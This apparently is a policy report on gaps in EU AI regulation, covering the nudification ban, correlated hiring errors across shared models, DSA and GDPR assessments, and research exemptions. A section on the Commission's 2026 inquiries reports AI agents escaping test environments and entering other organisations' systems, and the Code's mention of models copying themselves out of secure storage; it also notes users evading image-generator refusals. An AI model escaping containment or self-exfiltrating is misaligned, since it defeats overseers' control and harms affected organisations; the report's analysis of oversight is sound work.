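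The standard for safeguards is also open to dispute. Article 5 requires them to "reliably prevent" the material. The accompanying recital, which providers will prefer, treats them as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Its examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. Köver points out that users can get round the blocks OpenAI and Google place on requests for such images, so matching the leading companies may not be enough.

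The phrase "significant technical modification" matters most for open models. Rewording a request is clearly not such a modification, while retraining a model on thousands of nude photographs probably is. It is less clear whether the phrase covers downloading a ready-made add-on or deleting the few lines of code that run a filter, which takes little skill but does change the system. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a developer who publishes only a model's weights, because it applies to AI systems rather than models. The recital mentions open-source releases, but only of systems.

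Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image generator to make shoe advertisements doesn't breach Article 5. A teenager who uses one at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate doesn't breach it either, because the Act doesn't count someone who uses AI for personal purposes as a deployer. Making the image may well be a crime, but the victim has to rely on other laws.

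### Whether a ban was the better answer

An assessment would have protected nobody from the nudification sites, because a company whose product exists to make nude images of people without their consent already knows what the harm is. Under a ban, authorities also don't have to show that the model is advanced or that the use is on a list. The ban covers small developers as well as large ones, and it applies a year before any deployer has to carry out a FRIA under the general duty.

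The case is less clear for a general chatbot such as Grok, which has many lawful uses. The danger came from releasing an editing feature without adequate protection, which is the kind of mistake a compulsory assessment before release is meant to catch. The new rule may have much the same effect, since a provider can't know whether its safeguards are adequate without testing them. But the provider doesn't have to send the results to anyone, so an authority may see them only after the images have spread.

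EDRi and its co-signatories accept that the bans address real harms but object that legislators rushed them and should have used the Act's regular review of its list of prohibited practices. Their complaint about haste has some merit, because negotiators agreed the text on 7 May, about four months after the Grok scandal. However, the review would only have been a first step towards changing the law, so victims would have had to wait longer. The speed has left some important terms to be defined in guidance. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the bans began and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

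On the morning of 2 December, the first day of the ban, Mantzarlis and a colleague found that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) adds that the one site that seemed to have been taken down was governed by Estonian law. A first-day test can't show how well authorities will enforce the ban, but it shows that most of these operators saw no need to leave before it began.

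Mantzarlis also uploaded a photorealistic image of an AI-generated person to ten sites, to avoid harming anyone real. None rejected the image because of its content, eight began to undress the person without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. The ban protects only identifiable real people, so a site could claim that it would have refused a real photograph. He suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process images or set up a legally protected way to test the sites with photographs donated by volunteers.

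The sites' main defence is a box that users tick to confirm that they have consent. This looks inadequate, because a tick from the person who uploaded the photograph is not evidence that the person depicted consented. The recital says that a system intended for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A site could ask her to confirm it through a live video check, but that would drive away most of its current customers.

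Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A site in that category with a turnover of €2 million a year would face at most €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. An order to take the service off the market would hurt it more, if an authority can find the operator.

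For these sites, that authority will usually be national, and not every country is ready. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, The Brussels Times reports. Germany is further along. Köver writes that its regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work under the Act.

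Even perfect enforcement would miss part of what happened on X. For adults, the first ban covers only exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, and the recital expressly excludes realistic pictures of partial nudity that show neither. Article 5 would probably still allow many of the images in the campaigners' count, in which Grok put real women into underwear or bikinis. The definition is narrow for a reason, since a broader one could catch swimwear shops that let customers try on clothes virtually. But the ban doesn't protect a woman whose colleagues pass round a faked picture of her in a bikini, and unless the provider of a frontier model treats such pictures as a systemic risk, nobody has to assess the tool that made it.

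## Checking for harms across many deployments and before release

Suppose ten employers screen job applicants with AI, and each tool wrongly rejects 10% of suitable people. An employer that tests its own tool properly will find this error rate. But the test can't show whether the other nine employers reject the same people, which may matter more to an applicant than any one tool's error rate.

If the tools make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers rely on one model that makes the same mistake about a given applicant every time, the chance is 10%. The table shows the results for a million suitable people who each apply to all ten employers.

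| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate that each employer measures | 10% | 10% |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People whom no employer wrongly rejects | About 349,000 | 900,000 |
| People whom all ten wrongly reject | Practically none | 100,000 |

Adding up the ten employers' results wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the total number of mistakes is the same whether or not they share a model. With a shared model, more people are unharmed, but all ten employers reject the same 100,000 people.

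This can happen even if the tools are different. Suppose every tool wrongly rejects people whose CVs show several years off to care for a relative, these people make up 2% of suitable applicants, and the tools' other mistakes are independent. Each employer could still measure an error rate of 10%, but all ten would reject the same 20,000 people in every million suitable applicants.

To find such a pattern, someone has to follow the same applicants across at least two employers. If two employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants, and 1,000 suitable people apply to both, about 10 people will be rejected by both when the employers' errors are independent and about 100 when they share a model. A FRIA covers only the deployer's own process, so ten public employers could each complete one correctly without anybody making this comparison. Data protection law would make it awkward for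 them to pool real applicants' records, but an authority could run the same invented CVs through all ten tools.

### How similar the models' mistakes are

Researchers were studying this problem, which they call "algorithmic monoculture", before the current generation of chatbots. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues showed that when machine-learning systems share components, such as training data, the same person can get more uniform outcomes across those systems. They did not study large language models specifically.

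Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models to about 14,000. Good models agree when they are right, so they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In the group of 71, each question had three wrong options, so pairs choosing among them at random would have picked the same wrong answer a third of the time. They did so 60% of the time on average. In the group of 349, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

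The models may have given the same wrong answers partly because some questions had a plausible wrong answer. But models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often than others. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. Switching to different suppliers may therefore protect employers less against shared mistakes as models improve.

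The same researchers simulated a job market with real CVs and job descriptions, in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere (0.75^20). If all 20 used the same model and got the same ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants still got no interview, so many people can be rejected everywhere even when firms choose their models separately. These figures include unsuitable applicants, and every simulated firm had the same vacancy, so they don't measure wrongful exclusion.

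To study who is excluded, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten open models from ten companies. They tested both the "base" version of each model, which has only learned to predict text, and the version after "post-training", which turns it into a useful assistant. Each model chose between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They varied one candidate's apparent race, gender and age, and collected 121,600 decisions from each version.

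Post-training made the models better at choosing candidates on their qualifications but also made their choices more alike. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Among the post-trained models, this share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, gender and age. Age mattered most, with post-trained models 3.6% less likely than their base versions to call back older applicants. Eight of the ten models showed this shift.

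An employer testing one of these models might find a small age bias and consider it tolerable. The employer would not see the gap of 9.5 percentage points between the most and least excluded groups, which appears only when someone compares the models. Bone and colleagues conclude that evaluating models one at a time is not enough. But their candidates were fictional Americans applying for graduate jobs, and a model had to choose between two of them, which is simpler than most real hiring.

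Evidence from real applicants is more reassuring about complete monoculture, the extreme case in which different employers use exactly the same model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) uses data from pymetrics, a supplier of screening software. It compares how often applicants were rejected everywhere they applied with how often this would happen if each employer had rejected the same number of applicants at random. Very few people were screened by exactly the same model at different employers, which limited the effect of complete monoculture in this dataset. The result may not carry over to general-purpose models, since many suppliers can build their products on the same one.

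### Whether shared mistakes do more harm

Shared mistakes in hiring may matter less than they seem to, because employers have the same number of jobs to fill whichever tools they use. According to Kim and colleagues, Peng and Garg argue that monoculture can even benefit applicants on average, because the people every employer wants can choose where to work, while about as many people get hired. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) therefore examines who ends up with a job rather than who fails the screening. It also discusses Creel's argument that people excluded everywhere could reasonably reject the arrangement if a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than just move it to others.

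That proviso weakens the complaint when 100 suitable people compete for ten jobs, since 90 will be rejected anyway. But it still matters who they are, because if every tool marks down older applicants, the same group loses each time, whereas independent mistakes would spread the losses more widely.

The argument is much weaker for welfare benefits, because refusing one family usually doesn't help another. If one model leads three offices to deny housing benefit, a childcare subsidy and help with heating bills to the same family, the refusals can do far more harm than if they were spread over three families. Each office's FRIA would record only that office's refusal.

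### The four levels of systemic risk

The Code's assessment works best for harms that come from one model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* distinguishes four levels at which systemic risks can arise, and the Code's list of risk sources covers them unevenly.

| Level | What goes wrong | Relevant sources on the Code's list |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many products inherit one model's fault | Discriminatory bias, unreliable performance, the number of users |
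| Several models | Models fail in the same way, or failures arise between them | Collusion, conflict and other interactions, but not shared errors |
| Model and platform | A large platform spreads or amplifies a model's output | Distribution strategy, the number of end-users |
| Model and institution | A public authority or bank builds a model into its decisions | Level of human oversight, inappropriate use, vulnerability of the environment |

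Grok's sexual images on X are an example of harm at the platform level. At the institutional level, the paper's example is predictive policing that turns historical bias into decisions about where to send officers. A police force could catch that in its own area through its FRIA, so the use-level assessment helps most at this level.

When ten employers use the same model, the case belongs to the single-model level. The model's provider can count its business users, and under the Code it should treat their number as a possible source of risk. The Code is much less helpful at the level of several models, where ten employers might use ten different models that make the same mistakes. Each provider assesses the risks "stemming from the model" and could truthfully argue that its own model shuts nobody out of the job market.

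The list of sources is not exhaustive, though, and the Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to take account of relevant information about similar models. A conscientious provider could run the same CVs through its own model and its rivals' and report how often the models reject the same people. The Code doesn't expressly require this, and a provider could still exclude the risk by arguing that it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

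Some of the models involved would not be subject to the assessment. Bone and colleagues tested models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Even the largest would need about 48 trillion training tokens to reach the Act's compute threshold by the usual formula, so most or all of them are probably below it.

### False information that many products repeat

Suppose a model has learned the wrong deadline for registering to vote in a local election, and a news app, a voice assistant and a council's chatbot all run on it. A tester who asks each product 1,000 questions may find one wrong answer in each and report an accuracy of 99.9%. A resident who checks the deadline in all three gets the same wrong date each time and has good reason to believe it.

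This single-model risk becomes a platform risk if a search engine displays the answer above its results. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh treat an occasional error, such as a wrong birthday, as a local problem rather than a systemic one. But large numbers of plausible falsehoods can wear down people's trust in their sources of information, and correcting individual statements may not restore it.

Checking one model against another can miss errors, because two models that are both wrong often agree. This can also distort the model-level assessment, since developers often use one model to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate weaker models, because they mark shared mistakes as correct. The effect was larger when the judge and the model it marked came from the same company. A provider that measures false statements this way could report too low a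 rate, so it should check a sample of the marks against answers that people have verified.

Products built for specialists can have the same problem. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh cite a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that measured hallucination rates of 17% for a legal research tool from LexisNexis and 33% for tools from Thomson Reuters. If both sides in a case and the judge's clerk rely on the same tool, nobody may notice that it has misdescribed a precedent.

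The Code covers this harm directly. Its list of risk sources includes the tendency to hallucinate, and the examples that signatories must draw on include false content and risks to democratic processes. A provider may still drop the risk because such errors, like false statements about people, become rarer as models improve. At the level of use, a chatbot that answers general questions about an election is not normally high-risk, so nobody has to carry out a FRIA for it.

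### Failures between agents from different providers

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as sending messages or making purchases. When two agents interact, both can work as intended and still harm someone. Suppose the city's benefits agent closes a claim if the claimant doesn't answer a question within five days, but the claimant uses another company's personal AI assistant, which handles official letters once a week. If questions arrive evenly over the week, the answer will be too late about 29% of the time (two days out of seven).

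The city could have tested its agent on hundreds of people who answer their own letters and found nothing wrong, and the assistant's maker could have confirmed that the assistant answers every letter accurately. Claimants may not complain for weeks, because they think the assistant has dealt with the matter. The city could catch this in a good FRIA by asking how claimants reply, but Article 27 doesn't require it to ask about other people's software.

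Such failures arise at the level of several models. The Code's list covers them better than it covers shared errors, since it includes collusion, poor coordination, conflict and other interactions with AI systems. The supplier of the city's agent must consider them too. Under the amended Act's definitions, as Osborne Clarke reproduces them, reasonably foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, and Article 9 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to consider it. A claimant's assistant answering a letter would hardly count as misuse, but the exchange would then be part of the agent's ordinary use, which the supplier must assess anyway.

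Testing how different providers' agents interact is the harder problem. Ten providers with one agent each make 45 possible pairs, and every new release by one provider requires nine more tests. Larger groups can also fail in ways that no pair does. A provider usually can't test a rival's agent before its release, and when something goes wrong, each company has detailed records of only its own agent. A shared test environment would make more sense than ten separate programmes, but the Act doesn't require anyone to build one.

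### What the Act exempts before release

Harm can also occur while a model is still inside the company that made it. The FRIA can't help at this stage, since it concerns a deployer's first use of a high-risk system. The model-level assessment starts earlier, but Article 2 contains two exemptions for research that may limit it:

- Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service only for scientific research.
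- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU law continues to apply.

Whether the Act covers a company's use of its own unreleased model at work depends largely on whether that use goes beyond research. Under Article 3, a provider puts a *system* into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. But the duties for general-purpose *models* apply only when the model is placed on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A company could therefore argue that its internal model has never been placed on the market.

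Pistillo (2025) gives the fullest answer to this argument in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. To do useful work inside a company, a model needs tools, permissions and an interface, which make it part of a system. Recital 97 treats a provider's model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the duties for models start with internal use, and Article 2(8) covers only the time before that use.

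The same recital contains an exception that a provider would invoke. The duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An internal tool that ranks job applicants does not qualify because it affects their rights. A model that helps to write its successor may not affect anyone's rights directly, but it could well be essential to the company's next product.

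Article 2(6) probably doesn't exempt such a model either. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. To tell them apart, Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done on a laboratory scale under controlled conditions, and product research as work to develop or improve what a company makes. Under this test, a small model trained only to study how deception arises would be exempt, but one that makes the next model's training more efficient would not.

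Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Some pure science, such as the work at CERN, is done on an enormous scale, and a finding made out of curiosity can end up in a product. The GDPR also uses a broad concept of scientific research, which includes technological development and privately funded work. A court that adopted this concept could exempt much more of what AI companies do.

The table applies these arguments to five cases.

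| Activity | Do the Act's duties apply? |
|---|---|
| A company trains and tests a model that nobody uses for work yet | No, unless it tests in real-world conditions |
| A laboratory builds a model solely to study how deception arises | No |
| A company's EU office ranks job applicants with an unreleased model | Probably |
| A company's EU staff use an unreleased model to develop its successor | Disputed, but yes on Pistillo's reading |
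| A company does the same work entirely outside the EU | Probably not, unless the output is used in the EU |

The last case may matter most in practice, because many leading AI companies are American and do much of their development in the US. Even a broad reading of "putting into service" requires use in the EU. Pistillo suggests that EU-based staff who use the system, or its output, could meet this requirement.

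### How far the Code covers development and internal use

The Code covers more of the period before release than the Act clearly does. Samwald and colleagues define "use" to include use by the company itself, and a signatory must account in its Framework for the models it is developing or using as well as those it sells. The Code's lighter tests start during development. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk, and it requires the Model Report to describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It also defines insider threats to include a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's secure storage.

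However, a company that never releases a model has fewer duties. The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, so a model kept inside the company may get only the lighter tests unless their results show that more are needed. The company could also argue that the model falls outside the Act and therefore outside the Code. The Code applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Article 3(63) of the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

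This argument is hard to reconcile with the Code's wording. Signatories recognise that they should assess and mitigate risks during development, before release, and they agree to interpret the commitments in light of that purpose. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. If the Act doesn't apply to a model, breaking a commitment about that model may have no direct legal consequence.

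### The Commission's inquiries in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. The Commission now has to decide whether a failure during testing can breach Article 55. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

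The exemption has an exception for real-world testing, but an accidental escape from a simulated environment doesn't fit that exception well, even though the agents acted on real systems. The Act uses the phrase for temporary trials that a provider plans in advance, outside a laboratory, to test a system for its intended purpose.

The Commission could have a stronger argument based on timing. Article 2(8) exempts only activity before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. If a company was testing a version of a model that it already sold in the EU, or that its EU staff already used for ordinary work, the exemption might no longer apply. That depends on facts about each model and on whether the tested version counts as the same model.

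The Commission could also look at the company's procedures instead of the test. Article 55 requires providers of models on the market to assess systemic risks from development. If a company used the same weak containment for its released models, an escape would be evidence that it hadn't assessed those risks properly, even if the test was exempt. This seems the most promising argument, because it doesn't require the Commission to regulate research directly. Similarly, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would still have to show a risk at EU level, which may be why it asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

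Constantin reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or be delayed until January. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

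## Covering what is left through other laws and amendments

Other EU laws already cover some of the hazards that both assessments miss. The most useful duties are the DPIA and the risk assessment that the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires of the largest online platforms and search engines. The DSA duty depends on how many people use a service, and the DPIA depends on how an organisation uses personal data. Neither duty depends on whether the model is advanced or the use is on the AI Act's list.

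### The DSA's risk assessment

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as "very large". The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires these services to assess four categories of systemic risk, which *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* sets out:

- the spread of illegal content
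- negative effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

The services must repeat the assessment every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. They must also mitigate the risks, pay for an independent audit and publish the results, though they can remove confidential parts.

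Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The DSA doesn't limit systemic risk to the most advanced technology, so a platform can't leave discrimination out of its risk assessment on the ground that older services discriminate too. A risk also doesn't have to affect the Union market to count as systemic under the DSA, even though the EU adopted both laws under the same power to harmonise market rules.

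Unlike the AI Act, which deals with harm that spreads from a model to the products built on it, the DSA deals with harm that spreads among the users of one service. If a professional network with 60 million EU users uses a small, old model to recommend job candidates to employers, the network has to assess discrimination under the DSA, although the model's provider has no such duty under Article 55 of the AI Act. But a firm that sells a recruitment tool to 5,000 employers has no duty under Article 34 of the DSA, even if the tool ranks 10 million people, because the firm runs neither a platform nor a search engine.

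The DSA lists systemic risks without defining "systemic". This leaves platforms room to negotiate which risks count and exposes that decision to political pressure, and vague assessments are also hard to prove wrong.

### ChatGPT and other AI services

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 31 August 2026. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. She gives the compliance deadline as the end of November, but the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives it as four months after notification, in January 2027. Other AI tools, such as Grok on X and the AI summaries in Google Search, come under the DSA because they are part of a designated service.

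ChatGPT qualified for designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) through its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. But a teenager who confides in ChatGPT may never trigger a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to separate the product's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging.

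OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one. This seems plausible, since one conversation can move between searching and chatting. If they are right, OpenAI must assess the chatbot's effects on users' mental well-being, even if older models had the same effects. Otherwise, the DSA covers much less of the harm to vulnerable users.

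The designation also lets researchers vetted by the authorities request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and the measures against them. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers are entitled to any data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but that may not be much, because each answer normally goes to only one user.

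### Why the DSA assessment comes first

The AI Office alone supervises AI in very large platforms and search engines. For this AI, the European Parliament and Council describe the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit as the "first point of entry". The Commission's DSA staff start with those documents and may ask the AI Office about any assessment under the AI Act and whether a prohibition applies. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

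Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a platform that builds a model into its service is presumed to have met the Act's corresponding duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover.

This order probably helps with risks to rights, because a DSA assessment must include them. It is less suitable for the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, which a platform might not think to examine. A DSA assessment also covers only the platform's own service. If the same model ranks job applicants for other companies, a search engine's assessment reveals little about that use, so the presumption shouldn't excuse the provider from examining it.

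### The DPIA as a fallback

Many uses that don't need a FRIA still need a DPIA. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It lists three cases: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, large-scale use of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places.

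National authorities add their own cases in which the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Pandit and Rintamäki (2024), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, count 94 distinct conditions across the GDPR, European guidelines and the lists of 30 authorities, so whether a DPIA is required can depend on the country. They divide Annex III of the AI Act into 25 high-risk uses and conclude that 22 need a DPIA and the other three may need one.

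The retailer in case C therefore almost certainly needs a DPIA for its hiring tool. The duty applies even when a recruiter has the final say, if the decision is based on the tool's evaluation. The company behind the companion chatbot in case D will usually need one too, because users tell the chatbot about their health and sex lives. The GDPR has no grace period for older AI systems, so a bank that never has to carry out a FRIA for its credit-scoring system still has to do a DPIA.

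If a data protection authority learns from a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that a high risk remains, it can order the organisation to stop the processing. But the organisation itself judges whether the risk is high enough to consult the authority.

The usual method is also better at finding some risks than others. Pandit and Rintamäki describe an assessor who starts from an event, such as illegitimate access to data or its loss, then looks for its causes and its effects on people. This suits a stolen database but works poorly for a hiring tool that functions as designed and rates older applicants lower. EDRi and its co-signatories say that a good DPIA should consider all fundamental rights but that most organisations concentrate on data security. They add that some harms come from automation or a system's design, not from personal data. For example, a chatbot can give every voter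 the wrong registration deadline without using any personal data.

In hiring, the main weakness is how organisations carry out DPIAs, since the GDPR already lets the retailer examine discrimination properly. The DPIA may not apply at all to false information or failures between agents. The table shows how far existing duties cover each hazard.

| Hazard | Existing duties that cover at least part of it | What remains |
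|---|---|---|
| A private employer's tool discriminates | The employer's DPIA; the supplier's testing under Article 9 from December 2027 | Outsiders may never see the results, and older tools can escape Article 9 |
| A chatbot harms vulnerable users | The DSA for very large services; a DPIA for personal data | The effects of smaller companion apps on mental health |
| A tool makes sexual images of real people | The ban in Article 5; the DSA on very large platforms | Images that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, when made outside those platforms |
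| A smaller model carries a bias into many products | Article 9, for each high-risk product | Any check of the model itself |
| Many deployers reject the same people | Discrimination law, if a protected group loses out | Any duty to look for the pattern |
| Many products repeat the same false information | The DSA for very large platforms and search engines | The same error in smaller products |
| Agents from different providers fail together | Article 9, for the supplier of a high-risk agent | Ordinary assistants, and joint testing of agents |
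| A model causes harm before release | The Code, for signatories; a DPIA for personal data | Non-signatories, and most development outside the EU |

### Ways to change the rules

Several proposals aim to close the remaining gaps, and how easily the EU could adopt each one depends on which text it would have to change.

| Route | Who decides | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Update of the Code | The AI Office and the drafters, though companies choose whether to sign | The list of specified risks and the methods for assessing them |
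| Guidance | The Commission | How authorities interpret the Act, without binding the courts |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The compute threshold, and the uses within Annex III's existing areas |
| Article 112 review | The Commission, which reports and can propose changes | Nothing directly |
| New legislation | Parliament and the Council | Any provision, including Articles 3(65) and 27 |

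The Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III through a delegated act, but this would extend the FRIA to those uses only for public bodies and providers of public services. Other private deployers, such as retailers, would not be covered, because Article 27 itself lists the uses for which they must carry out a FRIA.

Under Article 112, the Commission considers each year whether to change Annex III or the list of prohibited practices. It must also report on the whole Act by August 2029.

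### Separating systemic risk from the choice of models

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh would let any general-purpose model count as a source of systemic risk, and would have legislators decide separately which providers must assess that risk. The criteria could be training compute, test results, the model's release date or the size of the company. The choice of providers would then openly reflect practical aims, such as sparing small firms or concentrating enforcement, without implying that smaller models are harmless.

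This would mainly help with discrimination, false information and sexual images. A provider covered by Article 55 could no longer leave a risk out of its assessment because older models also pose it. The proposal would not require anyone to assess a small open model unless legislators also lowered the threshold for coverage.

The main drawback would be a longer assessment. Without the word "specific", providers would need another way to exclude minor risks. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh think that requiring serious effects on health, safety, rights or society, together with the ability to spread, would be enough, and they would delete the condition about the Union market. That seems workable for the few large companies Article 55 covers, but it would be a heavy burden if legislators extended the duty to hundreds of smaller developers.

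Only new legislation can change the definition in Article 3(65). In the meantime, guidance could adopt the broad reading of "Union market", which includes harm to fundamental rights. This would take almost no effort and would settle one of the two main disputes about the definition, at least for the AI Office, though the dispute over "specific" would remain.

### Adding discrimination to the specified risks

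CDT and other civil society groups objected when the drafters removed discrimination from the Code's list of specified risks, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* calls its absence a significant gap. If discrimination were put back on the list, every signatory would have to assess it fully.

The tests would be cheap for a large AI company, but agreeing on limits would be harder because harm to rights depends so much on context. The drafters could start with a few tasks where the harm is clear, such as ranking job applicants and tenants. They could also have signatories use a common set of test cases, which would show whether different models reject the same people, a problem that none of the other proposals addresses as directly.

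An update to the Code could make this change without new legislation. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, suggests splitting the Code into three so that each chapter can change at its own pace. That would make it easier to revise the safety chapter without reopening the copyright rules.

A signatory could object that discrimination isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, and that the Code shouldn't require more than Article 55 does. Companies could also refuse to sign the new version. The Commission has some influence because it must publish an assessment of whether the Code is adequate and can consider how well it covers rights. Even so, a narrow addition that most companies accept may protect more people than a broad one that leads several to refuse.

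### Extending Article 27 to more private deployers

Parliament's 2023 text would have required a FRIA from private employers, and CECU still criticises the final Act's narrower scope. Hacker and colleagues, arguing from the principle of equal treatment, see no good reason to cover banks and insurers but not employers, whose hiring tools carry a similar risk of discrimination. They think Article 27 should cover either all private deployers of high-risk systems or none.

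Hacker and colleagues also doubt that the law can oblige private companies to respect every right in the Charter, because the EU's Court of Justice has applied only certain equality and social rights directly to companies. But a company can assess a harm without being bound by the Charter in the way a government is. The GDPR already requires private companies to assess risks to people's rights and freedoms. Hacker and colleagues themselves propose that private deployers assess risks to "interests protected by fundamental rights". Their objection is therefore more a reason to reword Article 27 than to exclude private companies from it.

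Equal treatment doesn't mean the law must require a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from all deployers or none. The law can treat deployers differently for a good reason, such as size. If a FRIA cost €20,000, a supermarket chain with 100,000 job applicants a year would pay 20 cents per applicant in the first year, while a shop with 50 would pay €400. A threshold based on the number of people assessed would cover the chain and exempt the shop.

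This change needs new legislation. Hacker and colleagues also propose a separate EU law on AI in employment, based on the Treaty's social policy provisions. That would take longer, but it could set rules for hiring tools without reopening the whole AI Act.

### Letting member states demand more

Some of this may be possible without changing EU law. Gill-Pedro (2025) argues in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that Article 27 sets only a minimum. Member states and their public bodies could carry out fuller FRIAs, or assess systems for which the Act requires none. A city could ask whether it needs a system at all, a question Article 27 omits, and decide not to use it.

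The argument depends on a distinction between making a product and using it. The Act fully harmonises the duties of providers, so a country can't demand a different design for the same tool. But Gill-Pedro compares a public body's decision whether to use a tool to a "selling arrangement" in EU trade law. Since the *Keck* judgment of 1993, national rules on how shops sell goods have generally not counted as barriers to trade if they treat domestic and imported goods alike. In Gill-Pedro's view, a supplier has no right under EU law to challenge a city that examines its tool more closely or decides not to use it.

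This is convincing for a city's own decisions, since nothing in the Act obliges it to use AI. It is less certain for a national law that imposes extra assessments on everyone. According to Recital 1, the Act prevents member states from restricting the "use" of AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to. For private employers, Article 2(11) offers a better basis, because it lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. It is unclear whether "workers" includes job applicants.

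Stricter national rules could cover public chatbots that Annex III doesn't list, and could require several agencies to test their tools on the same cases. The public bodies would bear most of the cost. Suppliers would face different questions in different countries, though they could still sell the same product everywhere. Protection would depend on where a person lives, which is a disadvantage, but a country that tries a fuller FRIA would produce evidence that other countries could use.

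### Reading the DSA and AI Act assessments together

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh propose a "reciprocal risk analysis" for AI that is part of a large platform. The platform would examine how AI changes its existing risks, and the model's risks would be reassessed for its use on that platform. Both assessments would also cover risks that arise only from the combination.

Suppose a model makes slightly worse job suggestions to women, and the platform's recommendation system shows each user more of what she has clicked on. The model's provider may find only a small bias and the platform may see only ordinary personalisation, but the bias and the personalisation together could keep women away from better-paid jobs. A joint analysis could find this combined effect and could also help with false information in search results and sexual images on social networks.

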